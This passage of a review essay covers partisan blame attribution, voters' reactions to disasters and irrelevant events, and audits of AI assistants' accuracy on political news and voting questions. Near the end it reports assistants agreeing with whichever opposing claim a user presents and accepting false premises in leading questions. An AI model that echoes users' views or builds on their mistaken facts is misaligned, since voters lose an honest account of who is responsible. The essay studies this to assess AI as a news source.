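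Some of this pattern could appear even if people answered correctly. Suppose a Republican governor leaves masks to the cities and a Democratic mayor imposes a mandate. A Republican who dislikes the mandate is right to hold the mayor responsible and not the governor. A Democrat who wanted a mandate but had none could reasonably blame Trump for refusing to order one, while a Republican who disliked a mandate could truthfully say that Trump had not imposed it. Jin and colleagues related people's answers to their party and their opinion of the rules, which cannot show how many of them were mistaken. People may also sincerely disagree about which level of government should act in a crisis. *Blame Attribution, Partisanship, and Federalism* (2022) distinguishes this explanation from opportunistic blame. Voters who dislike a rule also haven't necessarily noticed a performance failure, since a competent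 official can impose a rule that some voters oppose.

### Information about powers and verdicts from experts

Some information seems to shift the views of both parties' supporters in the same direction. *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System* (Malhotra, 2008) found that seeing officials' job titles had this effect on whom Republicans and Democrats blamed for the response to Hurricane Katrina. The titles did not increase the divide between them, although the parties disagree about federalism in general.

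Graham and Singh found something similar in another experiment with 1,099 people in May 2020. Some participants read facts suggesting that the president had a lot of control over the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, and others read facts suggesting that he had little. The first group rated Trump more responsible for the agency's performance, by 23 points among Democrats and 20 among Republicans. Both sides could therefore learn about the president's powers, but this moved their ratings of the agency's work in opposite directions. Reading that Trump had a lot of control lowered Democrats' ratings by 10 points and raised Republicans' by 5.

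A neutral expert who says outright who is to blame may have less success. In *When politicians and governments fail, people blame the other party*, Lyons and Jaeger (2014) had people read an invented news article about a state that had failed to balance its budget and had its credit downgraded. They varied which party held the governorship and the legislature. In some versions, a spokesperson for a credit-rating agency said who was at fault.

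Without the spokesperson, people blamed a governor from their own party about as much as one from the other party. When the spokesperson blamed the governor, people blamed a governor from the other party much more but ignored the spokesperson if the governor was from their own. The neutral testimony therefore created a partisan gap that had barely existed without it. *Who Do Voters Blame for Policy Failure?* (2014), which reports this experiment, concludes that people use unbiased information to attack the other party. Lyons and Jaeger caution that they tested only one kind of information, about an invented failure in state politics, a subject people may know little about.

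The difference may be that readers judge for themselves when given a job title or a fact about a budget, while the spokesperson gave them a verdict. If so, a news source, including an AI assistant that adapts to its user's politics, could get both sides to agree on who holds which powers without getting them to agree on who failed. No experiment described here compared the two kinds of information directly.

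### When opposite conclusions are reasonable

Researchers have usually explained selective attribution as motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion that suits their party because they want it to be true. Graham and Singh offer another explanation. People who already think the president is competent have reason to see a good outcome as the president's work and a bad one as somebody else's. People who think the president is incompetent have reason to do the opposite. Graham and Singh prove from Bayes' rule that

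responsibility after good news − responsibility after bad news ∝ chance of a good outcome if the president is responsible − chance of a good outcome if not

Here "responsibility" is the voter's estimate of the chance that the president is responsible, and ∝ means the two sides are proportional and have the same sign.

In the example of the mayor and her bridge, the failure rates are the same as before, and there is an even chance that the outcome was outside her control. An admirer and a critic agree on these probabilities and differ only in their prior belief about the mayor.

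| | Admirer | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she is good, before | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that she is good, after a collapse | 71% | 13% |
| Chance that the outcome was in her control, before | 50% | 50% |
| The same, after a collapse | 41% | 57% |
| The same, after a term without a failure | 55% | 44% |

The collapse makes the admirer less inclined to hold the mayor responsible and the critic more inclined to, although both follow Bayes' rule exactly. Both also think less of her, but the admirer's belief that she is good falls only to 71%, whereas it would fall to 57% if he blamed her entirely.

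Graham and Singh's evidence favours this explanation over party loyalty. Before two of the experiments, they measured how competent people thought the president was and how strongly they identified with a party. People with complete faith in Trump's competence reacted to good news by giving him 22 points more responsibility than people with no faith in it did. For Biden, the difference was 15 points. After accounting for these beliefs, Graham and Singh found that party identity made little further difference. Beliefs about competence would also explain why selective attribution was weaker under Biden, whose competence divided the parties less.

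In one of Bisgaard's experiments, Danish supporters of left-wing parties outside the centre-left government gave credit and blame much as the government's own supporters did. They had no governing party of their own to defend, but they may well have expected a left-leaning government to do a good job. Loyalty to the left as a whole could also explain the result.

The evidence does not rule out motivated reasoning. Beliefs about competence were closely correlated with party identity under Trump, so their effects are hard to separate, and party loyalty may have shaped those beliefs. When Graham and Singh held beliefs about competence constant, Republicans with stronger party identity were more selective in attributing responsibility to Biden.

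The researchers also told half the participants in the Biden experiment to be even-handed and warned them that they would have to justify their answers. If people had been bending their reasoning to suit their party, this should have made them less selective, but it had no detectable effect. The estimate is so imprecise that the warning could have removed more than half of the partisan gap without the experiment detecting it. Many people may also have misunderstood the instructions, since 42% of those who received no warning said they had received one.

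A better test would compare people who expect the same performance from an official but differ in party loyalty. Researchers could describe a fictional official's record, assign the official a party at random, and ask participants how competent they think the official is. They could then tell participants about a failure and ask how much they blame the official. If participants with equal expectations still blamed an official from the other party more, loyalty would be the likely reason. Researchers would need to measure expectations after participants see the party label, because some may treat the party itself as evidence of competence.

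Researchers could also ask people what they think of the incumbent after the bad news. Graham and Singh asked their competence questions beforehand, so the answers cannot show whether opinions changed. A reasonable admirer makes excuses for the mayor but still thinks somewhat less of her. Supporters who accept that a failure happened, and that she might have caused it, but do not lower their opinion at all are protecting her. Lyons and Jaeger's participants look more like this second group. Ignoring an expert completely makes sense only for people who think the expert would have blamed their party whatever had happened, and researchers would need to measure that suspicion before calling them biased.

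## Disasters, shark attacks and football: hidden failures and bad luck

In the studies of partisan blame, people knew that something had gone wrong. But voters can also overlook a failure, or punish an official for something no official could have prevented. Natural disasters let researchers study both mistakes, because a government can prepare for a hurricane but cannot cause or stop one.

### Voters rewarded relief but not protection

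Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, asked whether Americans reward presidents for protecting them from disasters or only for helping afterwards. They collected data on votes, disaster damage and federal spending in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They counted money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, as relief, and money spent beforehand, such as on flood control or hurricane planning, as preparedness. They compared each county with itself at other elections, so lasting differences between counties could not explain the results, and they also removed national swings.

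Raising disaster relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election raised the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.8 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of preparedness spending by checking whether counties suffered less damage after receiving more of it. A 1% increase in spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Because the damage was about 70 times as large as the spending, each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage within four years. Flood defences last longer than that, and after allowing for wear and interest, Healy and Malhotra put the total benefit at about $15 per dollar.

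That figure is rough, and the margin of error on the four-year estimate runs from about $1.60 to $13. The figure is also an average over past projects, so the next project may be worth less if the government built the most urgent ones first. Even the bottom of the range suggests that preparedness saved more than it cost.

Government spending shifted towards disaster relief, which voters rewarded. Relief spending rose from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 before the 2004 election, after adjusting for inflation. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53, excluding firefighting grants that mostly concerned terrorism. Healy and Malhotra argue that voters' behaviour helps explain this shift, but their data do not prove it. A run of major disasters between 1989 and 1992 also expanded the federal role, and critics of the government's response mostly complained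 about how it treated victims.

It is less clear that voters ignored preparedness because they had not heard of it. Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes; relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not, even though residents almost certainly saw the debris. Many voters may have preferred to receive money themselves. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they could not test whether more reporting would have changed how people voted.

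Disasters can make people care about preparedness for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64% of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. That same year, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. In a mid-2008 survey, only 2% named hurricane protection as their single top concern. The difference between the two questions probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

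One federal programme offers a hint that voters reward preparedness they can see. In the late 1990s, Project Impact gave 57 communities up to $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders in the planning. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere. But officials chose the communities, which may have differed from others in ways that also affected the vote.

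### The shark attacks of 1916

Healy and Malhotra found no clear evidence that presidents lost votes because of damage itself. In *Blind Retrospection*, Achen and Bartels (2004) had argued that voters regularly punish governments for droughts, floods and even shark attacks. Their most famous example is from New Jersey, where sharks killed four people in the summer of 1916. Holidaymakers stayed away, leaving resorts about three-quarters empty in high season, and some people blamed President Woodrow Wilson for not solving the problem. That November, Wilson's vote in the state's four beach counties was about 3 percentage points lower than Achen and Bartels expected from his result there in 1912 and from changes elsewhere in the state.

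In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, Fowler and Hall (2016) rechecked this result and looked for similar effects in other elections. Achen and Bartels (2018) defended the result in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*.

| Did voters punish the president? | Fowler and Hall | Achen and Bartels in reply |
|---|---|---|
| After shark attacks in general | Across 97 fatal attacks from 1872 to 2012, the president's party lost 0.5 points in the affected county, which could be chance | Most attacks do little economic harm and nobody blames the president, so they should not matter |
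| In New Jersey's beach counties | Of 396 ways to make the comparison, 91% gave a smaller loss and 74% gave a result that could be chance | Comparisons that allow for immigrant voters and local party bosses give losses of 2.8 to 3.7 points |
| In beach towns | 2.9 to 4.2 points in Ocean County after corrections, which could be chance, and no loss across all four counties | About 10 points in Ocean County |

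The disagreement about Ocean County is largely about whether to include Seaside Park, a town with 90 voters in 1916. Achen and Bartels left it out because they believed it had split in two since 1912. Fowler and Hall found that its boundaries had not changed. Putting it back cut the estimated loss from 12.8 points to 5.6.

Achen and Bartels then searched old newspapers and handwritten election returns and found that Seaside Heights, the settlement next to Seaside Park, had no polling place in 1912. Its residents belonged to a township on the mainland, but voting there would have meant travelling more than 11 miles with two train connections. They probably voted in Seaside Park, as Achen and Bartels had assumed, until Seaside Heights became its own borough in 1913. The evidence is persuasive, but the result depends on where a few dozen people voted, which makes it a fragile basis for a theory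 of democracy.

Fowler and Hall's most damaging test, which did not depend on local history, compared coastal and inland counties in 593 state results from presidential elections with no recent fatal shark attack. The difference was at least as large as the one in New Jersey in 32% of them, and statistically significant in 27%, when only 5% should have been. Coastal counties often swing together for reasons unrelated to shark attacks, so the usual formulas exaggerate how unlikely such a difference is. Achen and Bartels had put the probability of such a difference arising by chance at less than one in a hundred, but Fowler and Hall put it nearer one in three.

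Achen and Bartels objected that this test ignores each state's politics and that their critics never said what else could have hurt Wilson on the coast. They also noted that a coastal loss, rather than a difference in either direction, would turn up only about one time in seven. The statistician Andrew Gelman, reviewing the exchange in *Just when you thought it was safe to go back into the water* (2019), thought the objection missed the point. If coastal counties often diverge without sharks, their divergence in 1916 is weak evidence that sharks were the cause, even if nobody can name another cause.

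The shark attacks may have reduced Wilson's vote, but the data cannot establish that they did. Both sides now agree that shark attacks do not usually affect elections. Achen and Bartels maintain that their broader claim also rests on droughts, wet spells and economic swings. According to *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026), a new study of the 1916 case, recent research on such events has reached contrasting conclusions.

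### Do football results move votes?

Football matches are a cleaner test of whether voters punish bad luck, because governments don't affect the results. Healy, Malhotra and Mo reported in 2010 that a win by the local college team in the ten days before an election raised the incumbent party's share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points. They suggested that people in a good mood think better of whoever is in office.

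In 2015, Fowler and Montagnes tested several predictions that should hold if college football games really affect elections. As they recount in *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, the effect should be stronger where people care more about college football, in the team's home county, and when the incumbent is personally seeking re-election. Professional football should have a similar effect. None of these predictions held, and they concluded that the original result was probably a fluke. Achen and Bartels disagreed, pointing to several later studies that tended to support the original result, including one on professional sports and votes for mayor.

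Two of the original researchers, Malhotra and Mo, then joined Graham and Huber to repeat the football study and earlier studies of droughts, floods and tornadoes, using plans registered in advance. They published the results in *Irrelevant Events and Voting Behavior*. In *Update on estimates of effects of college football games on election outcomes* (2022), Fowler and Montagnes disagreed with the four researchers about what the football results meant. They reported that, in their simulations, the new estimates were about what a fluke would produce and much weaker than a true effect of the original size would produce. They also denied that the new football study was an independent replication, because its data and design were so similar to the original's.

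In their response, *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?*, Graham and his co-authors accepted that the evidence was weaker than earlier research had suggested, but said that Fowler and Montagnes had overstated the case against it. They argued that researchers should focus on the tests that theory best supports and use all the available years, rather than run many tests and give extra weight to elections outside the original sample.

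Evidence from Ireland favours the sceptics. Müller and Kneafsey (2021), in *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events*, matched sports results to votes for individual candidates in Irish general elections from 1922 to 2020 and local elections from 1942 to 2019. They found that match results did not affect the vote. In a summary for The Loop, they suggest that Irish voters know a lot about politics and often meet their politicians, so they have less need to rely on their mood when voting. If so, the finding may not apply to American voters.

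An effect as large as the original 1.6 points now looks unlikely, although a much smaller one could still exist. Fowler and Montagnes go further and argue that people should believe in the effect less than they did before anyone studied it. This can follow from Bayes' rule, because a surprising first result should raise a sceptic's belief only a little, and several failed predictions can more than cancel that increase.

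### When a disaster tells voters something

Even if voters do turn against incumbents after disasters, they may have good reason to. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018), in *Learning about Voter Rationality*, point out that a disaster changes what voters can learn about an official. A mayor can't prevent a flood, but voters can learn something about her competence from how well she warns, evacuates and shelters people, which they would not have seen in a quiet term.

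Suppose, as in the bridge example, that half of all mayors are good and that a challenger has a 0.35 chance of being good. In a term without a flood, every mayor copes, so voters learn nothing and re-elect them all. In a flood, good mayors evacuate people in time in 80% of cases and bad mayors in 40%. Out of 100 mayors in flooded towns, 10 good ones and 30 bad ones fail to evacuate people in time. A mayor who fails has a 0.25 chance of being good, which is lower than the challenger's 0.35, so voters replace all 40.

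The voters in this example choose well. After the floods they replace 40 mayors, 10 of them good, and can expect 14 of the replacements to be good, which raises the share of good mayors from 50% to 54%. But a researcher comparing flooded towns with dry ones would find that floods caused 40% of mayors to lose their jobs, and might conclude that voters blame mayors for the rain. Floods hurt incumbents here only because voters favoured them to begin with. If voters had preferred the challengers, a flood could have saved the mayors who handled it well.

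Researchers can test this defence by checking whether voters respond to the disaster or to how the government handled it. Healy and Malhotra's results fit a response to the handling, since relief affected votes and damage did not clearly do so. But the relief that won votes was money paid to individuals, who may have been grateful without judging the president's competence. The defence cannot explain any effect of football results on votes, because they give officials nothing to respond to.

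This defense of voters can also become too flexible, because someone with enough ingenuity could use it to justify almost any vote. For example, Fowler suggested to Gelman that voters in 1916 might have learned that the government would not help them in a crisis. Fowler and Hall make a similar complaint about Achen and Bartels, who fault voters for punishing presidents after shark attacks and droughts, and for failing to punish them after the 1918 influenza pandemic. Fowler proposes that the two sides agree in advance on which results would count as evidence of irrationality.

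### Reporting risks early and comparing similar places

To help voters notice hidden failures, a news source would have to report risks before they turn into disasters. If a neglected bridge has a 2% chance of collapsing during a mayor's term, a newspaper that covers only collapses has a 2% chance of exposing the neglect. It would do better to report overdue inspections, unspent repair money and the number of people who cross the bridge each day. Healy and Malhotra suspect that journalists prefer dramatic rescues to this kind of story.

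Early warnings also have a credibility problem. If a newspaper predicts that a neglected bridge will fall, it will be wrong 98 times out of 100, and readers may start to ignore it. But a report that the bridge is eight years overdue for inspection is true whether or not the bridge falls, and anyone with the records can check it. Brazil's audits similarly revealed misspent money to voters without a road having to crumble first.

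To keep voters from punishing politicians for bad luck, a news source would have to compare places that faced the same shock. Suppose a flood closes a town's main road for 30 days. A voter can't tell from that number alone whether the town was slow to reopen it. If nine other towns on the river had the same flooding and reopened their roads in 12 days on average, voters have reason to question the mayor's response. If the other towns took 35 days on average, she did slightly better than that average.

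The comparison works because it removes what the towns have in common:

town's result − average result of similar towns = difference in how well officials did + difference in local luck

Comparing towns that faced the same shock can make their results much more informative about officials' competence. Suppose competence and local luck account for equal amounts of the variation in outcomes, and shared shocks such as floods account for nine times as much as either. Competence then explains only about 9% of the variation. If we subtract the average outcome of many towns that faced the same shock, competence explains half of the variation that remains.

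The school letters in Chile and the leaflets in Senegal suggest that people respond to comparisons. But neither trial involved a disaster, and neither shows whether comparisons would stop voters from punishing governments for bad luck.

A poor comparison can mislead. Fowler and Hall's test shows that coastal and inland counties often differ for reasons unrelated to the event under study, and two towns on the same river may too if one lies lower. Comparisons also hide failures that every town shares. If all ten mayors neglected their flood defences, each will look average, and voters would need an engineer's estimate of the damage that proper defences would have prevented. Even for a simple comparison of how quickly roads reopened, an AI assistant can help a voter only if someone has recorded and published the dates.

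## How accurately AI assistants report political news

Even when someone has published the facts about a government's record, an AI assistant has to find them and report them correctly. The effect of its mistakes depends on how many people get political news from AI assistants.

### Who asks assistants about the news

Few people get their news mainly from AI assistants. In the Reuters Institute's international survey, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, and only 1% called AI their main source. Use was highest among the youngest group (17%, compared with 5% of the oldest) and among people extremely interested in news (about 19%, compared with 7% of those not very interested). So far, assistants mostly reach people who would have heard about a government failure, such as a bridge collapse, anyway.

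The most common use among these users was asking a follow-up question (42%), ahead of getting the latest news (35%) and summaries (34%). A third had asked a chatbot whether a news source was reliable. By answering follow-up questions, an assistant could help people work out who is responsible for a failure. Someone who has read about a bridge collapse, for example, may want to know who was supposed to inspect the bridge.

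In a survey of 27 countries and territories, 9% of people said they used chatbots for news, and 4% said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original report. So close to half of those users say they regularly open the original, though they may overstate how often. Among everyone surveyed, 19% said they regularly clicked through from search engines and 17% from social media. If people read only the chatbot's answer, publishers lose visitors and some of the income that pays for reporting.

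Estimates of how many Americans use AI assistants for election information vary widely. CSIS's *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?* cites a study in which 9% planned to use them to research the 2026 midterms. In Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% of registered voters planned to ask them for political information. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a survey in which two in five Americans had already looked up election information with AI, which could include checking when the polls close. Many people also read AI answers without choosing to. Pew Research Center figures in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) show that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries above their search results.

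### Three audits of answers about the news

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint project of the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. They collected more than 3,000 answers, including 2,709 to 30 questions that all the broadcasters used. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of these 2,709 answers. About 31% had a significant problem with sourcing, 20% with accuracy and 14% with missing context.

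An answer can be true and still have a sourcing problem, such as citing a page that doesn't support the claim or citing no sources. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, three times as often as any other assistant. Without Gemini, the overall figure of 45% would have been about 34%.

The journalists also began each question by asking the assistant to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which most users would not do. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from one of the station's satirical programmes as fact. The graders also had an interest in the results, because they work for broadcasters that compete with assistants for audiences and that want regulators to consider how easily people can find public broadcasters' content.

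Forum AI, which evaluates AI systems, reached a much harsher verdict in May 2026. Its *Introducing NewsBench* covers 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on subjects from foreign affairs to health care. Experts from both American parties defined a good answer, and Forum AI adjusted a set of AI judges until they agreed with the experts 86% of the time. About 30% of all answers contained a factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

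In Forum AI's best-known result, 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of these answers contained a factual error. More than half of the election answers therefore failed only because of bias or their sources. Mistakes by the AI judges could inflate the 90% figure. If the judges wrongly failed flawless answers on 7% of checks, and each answer faced three independent checks, about one flawless answer in five would fail (1 − 0.93³ ≈ 0.20).

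Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found much higher accuracy. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they gave six models 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, about details in each day's BBC reports. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%.

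This was an easier test because BBC articles are easy to find on the web and a model choosing between five options can sometimes rule out the wrong ones. Voters asking about their mayor don't provide a list of options. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options on one day in April, the best systems' scores fell by 11 to 13%.

### Questions about voting

Voters also ask assistants who is on the ballot. For a Washington Post test published in October 2026, Schaul and Duncan asked six popular chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every American county, and analysed more than 3,000 of them. They found that 48% of the guides did not name the address's congressional district, and 22% of those that did named the wrong one. About 41% of all the guides therefore named the right district.

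If an AI assistant gives a voter the wrong district, the voter will judge the wrong representative. Google's AI Mode placed one Maryland address in the neighbouring district and listed Steny Hoyer as running there, although he had announced his retirement in January. Claude and Alexa+ gave the wrong district for more than one in five addresses. ChatGPT, AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest mistakes, but only because they usually named no district.

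In their replies to the Post, the companies mostly described their safeguards and did not contest the errors. OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT shows its sources so people can check them. Google cited automatic checks against trusted data, and Anthropic cited a partnership with Democracy Works, which supplies official voting information. OpenAI has a similar partnership. Amazon said it had found the cause of Alexa's errors and stopped Alexa from making voter guides. ChatGPT's responses also seemed to change after the Post contacted OpenAI, so anyone repeating the test might get different results.

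In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June 2026 on voting rules in ten states. In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Most of the rest left out something a voter might need. In Spanish, 55% were accurate and complete. GPT-5.5 did best in English with 89%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%.

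Many mistakes came from rules that had changed. Every model except Gemini gave Arizona's deadline for fixing a signature problem on a mail ballot as five business days after the election, when the 2026 limit was five calendar days. De la Fuente and colleagues chose several states because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the results probably overstate the error rate for the whole country. They also tested five of the models through developer interfaces rather than the apps voters use.

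States United, which tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries on similar questions, found errors in 8.2% and 6.9% of answers in September and October 2025. It found none in January and February 2026, but during that second round Google began replacing its written summaries with lists of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses were only links, with no statements that could be wrong. When researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate 89% of the time.

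### Why the error rates do not show a trend

The table lists the six audits in order of testing or, where the test date is unclear, publication.

| Audit | Systems and date | Questions | Graders | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | Free ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, May–June 2025 | 30 news questions | Broadcasters' journalists | 45% had a significant problem |
| States United | ChatGPT and Google AI, September 2025 to February 2026 | Voting rules and candidates | Researchers using official sources | Errors fell from 7–8% to 0% |
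| Suzgun and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, February 2026 | Details in same-day BBC reports | Automatic marking | 69% to 96% correct |
| Forum AI | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, published May 2026 | Politics, economy, health and other news | AI judges | 30% had a factual error |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Muse Spark, June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states | Analysts, after a first check by AI | 71% accurate and complete in English |
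| Schaul and Duncan | Six chatbots, published October 2026 | Races and candidates at an address | Washington Post | 22% of the districts named were wrong |

The last column shows nearly perfect results in early 2026 and worse ones afterward, probably because the later tests asked harder questions or counted more things as failures, rather than because assistants got worse. Even within the EBU's audit, results varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers about whether President Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

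Which assistant comes out best varies between audits. Grok came second of six in February's BBC test but last of four in Forum AI's test, published three months later. OpenAI's GPT-5 came fifth in the BBC test, while its ChatGPT came first in Forum AI's. The companies may have changed their models between the tests, but such large reversals suggest that the rankings depend heavily on what the auditors asked and how they marked the answers.

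Progress is easier to judge when the same test is repeated. The BBC found significant problems in 51% of answers in a study published in February 2025, and in 37% when it repeated the exercise for the EBU's report that summer. But NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that the leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of its tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). One possible reason for the increase is that assistants had become more willing to answer. Refusals fell from 3% to 0.5% in the BBC and EBU tests.

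None of these audits names GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. The Post may have tested some newer models in the autumn, but it identified only the products, not the model versions. The most recent results for named models therefore date from June 2026 and are old by this field's standards.

### Which sources assistants use

De la Fuente and colleagues found that when AI assistants answered questions about voting rules, 60% of their citations were to government sites and about 25% were to civic nonprofits, with no tendency to cite partisan sites. Citing more official sources did not make a model more accurate. The two best models were GPT-5.5, with 95% of its citations to official sources, and Gemini, with 38%. Answers without citations were much worse, and only a third of them were complete.

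The sources were more mixed when Forum AI asked about politics in general. About 15% of answers cited a foreign state-controlled outlet, rising to 35% for questions about foreign policy. More than 45% cited a commercial source, such as a retailer or consulting firm. When asked what liberals think of gun regulation, Claude and Grok both cited a blog run by an online ammunition shop, while better answers used opinion polls.

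Users can also steer an assistant towards partisan sources. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic advice on the mayoral primary. Claude linked to voter guides and recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, as the better choice for stopping a Republican candidate. An assistant's recommendation can depend on what each user asks for, whereas a newspaper's endorsement, which can be just as partisan, is the same for all its readers.

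When little reliable information is available, a chatbot's answer can depend on an obscure website. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district, citing a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who told the Post he was "just a guy with a laptop," was surprised that ChatGPT had used it and has since corrected the page. Another site, produced largely with AI tools, was among the sources chatbots cited most often for their voter guides.

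Suzgun and colleagues found a similar problem with news in Hindi, where the models answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 89 to 91% in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi but cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages often reported different details. Similarly, in a town whose newspaper has closed, an assistant might rely on a distant source that mentions the bridge but not the inspections. De la Fuente and colleagues also warn that their results may not extend to local matters, which get less attention from officials and journalists than elections do.

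Suzgun and colleagues found that different assistants draw on different sources for the same event. Two neighbours who ask different assistants about the same event may therefore read accounts based on different reporting without knowing it. That makes an assistant's answer a weaker source of common knowledge than a newspaper front page they both read.

### Bad search results or bad use of good ones

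An assistant can give a wrong answer because its search didn't find a correct source or because it misused one that it found. Suzgun and colleagues traced more than 70% of errors to the search, including cases where the model found nothing useful. When the model found a correct source, it almost always gave the correct answer. Turning off web search reduced accuracy by 31 to 46%.

BBC reports usually state their facts clearly. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on less clear evidence. To rule out search errors, they gave the models evidence from official voting guides, in which parties explain their positions for the 2025 German and Dutch elections. They then asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash what each party thought about each issue. They ran the tests between 20 May and 5 June 2026.

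In some versions, the model received the party's explanation, rewritten in a standard form. In others, Peters and colleagues removed it, changed it or added other passages. Three smaller AI models then checked whether the answers were faithful to the evidence, impartial and no more certain than the evidence allowed. The table shows the average scores for the German election.

| Evidence the model received | Score |
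|---|---|
| The party's explanation | 97% |
| The explanation among four similar but irrelevant passages | Within 1 point of 97% |
| An opposing party's position in place of the party's own | Within 1 point of 97% |
| No relevant evidence | 86% |
| A vague version of the explanation | 85% |
| The explanation and a passage that contradicts it | 80% |

The models handled clear evidence well, even when it contradicted what they might have learned in training. They did worse when the evidence did not settle the question. When the explanation was missing, GPT-5.4 gave no answer, while Claude and Qwen usually pointed out the gap but often answered from memory anyway. These answers were correct 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen, probably because the models' training data covered the parties. Models are less likely to have learned much about a small-town mayor.

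Contradictory evidence is the most relevant case for accountability, because officials who may be at fault usually deny it. If the mayor blames the region and the region blames the mayor, an assistant should report both claims and say that the question is unsettled. In the German test, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted whichever passage came first. An assistant that did this with search results could blame the official whose account appeared lower on the page. This did not happen in the Dutch test, so it may depend on the language or the parties.

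The models also tended to soften strong political language, especially from parties far from the centre. This might matter if an auditor reports fraud and the assistant calls it an irregularity. But the AI judges agreed less about softening than about other kinds of bias, and Peters and colleagues did not have people check the judges' decisions. The scores combine different kinds of mistake, so a score of 80% does not mean one answer in five was false.

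### When the question itself is misleading

A voter who misremembers a news story may ask an AI assistant why the mayor cancelled an inspection that in fact took place. If the assistant accepts the mistake, the voter may wrongly blame the mayor. Suzgun and colleagues tested models on such questions by slightly changing the facts in them. Models that had answered 88 to 96% of ordinary questions correctly got only 19 to 70% of these right. The most vulnerable model accepted the false fact and based its answer on it 64% of the time.

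Assistants seem to do better with well-known falsehoods. The six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested rejected false or misleading claims about elections in 91% of their English answers, though only Grok rejected the claim in a leading question about people collecting other voters' ballots in North Carolina. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which reports an August test with NewsGuard, also found that assistants did surprisingly well. Journalists have often already checked well-known claims, so an assistant can find the correction, whereas a false rumour about a local bridge may have no published correction.

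The wording of a question can change an assistant's answer even when the question contains no false information. Forum AI gave the models two opposing claims, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever claim it received, while Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini did not take sides. If an assistant agreed with users in the same way about whether a mayor was to blame for a disaster, the mayor's admirers and critics could each find support for what they already believed.

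### Do the audits test news about government performance?

The three audits of voting questions tested whether assistants correctly answer questions about the rules, districts and candidates. Peters and colleagues tested answers about what parties promise or believe. None of these studies shows whether an assistant would tell a voter that the incumbent had done a bad job, or identify the official responsible for a failure.

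The news audits come somewhat closer. The EBU's questions included how President Trump had calculated his tariffs, which was a particular official's decision. Suzgun and colleagues mostly tested isolated details. In one Turkish question, based on coverage of a district mayor's resignation, they asked when the district had separated from its neighbour, not why the mayor had resigned.

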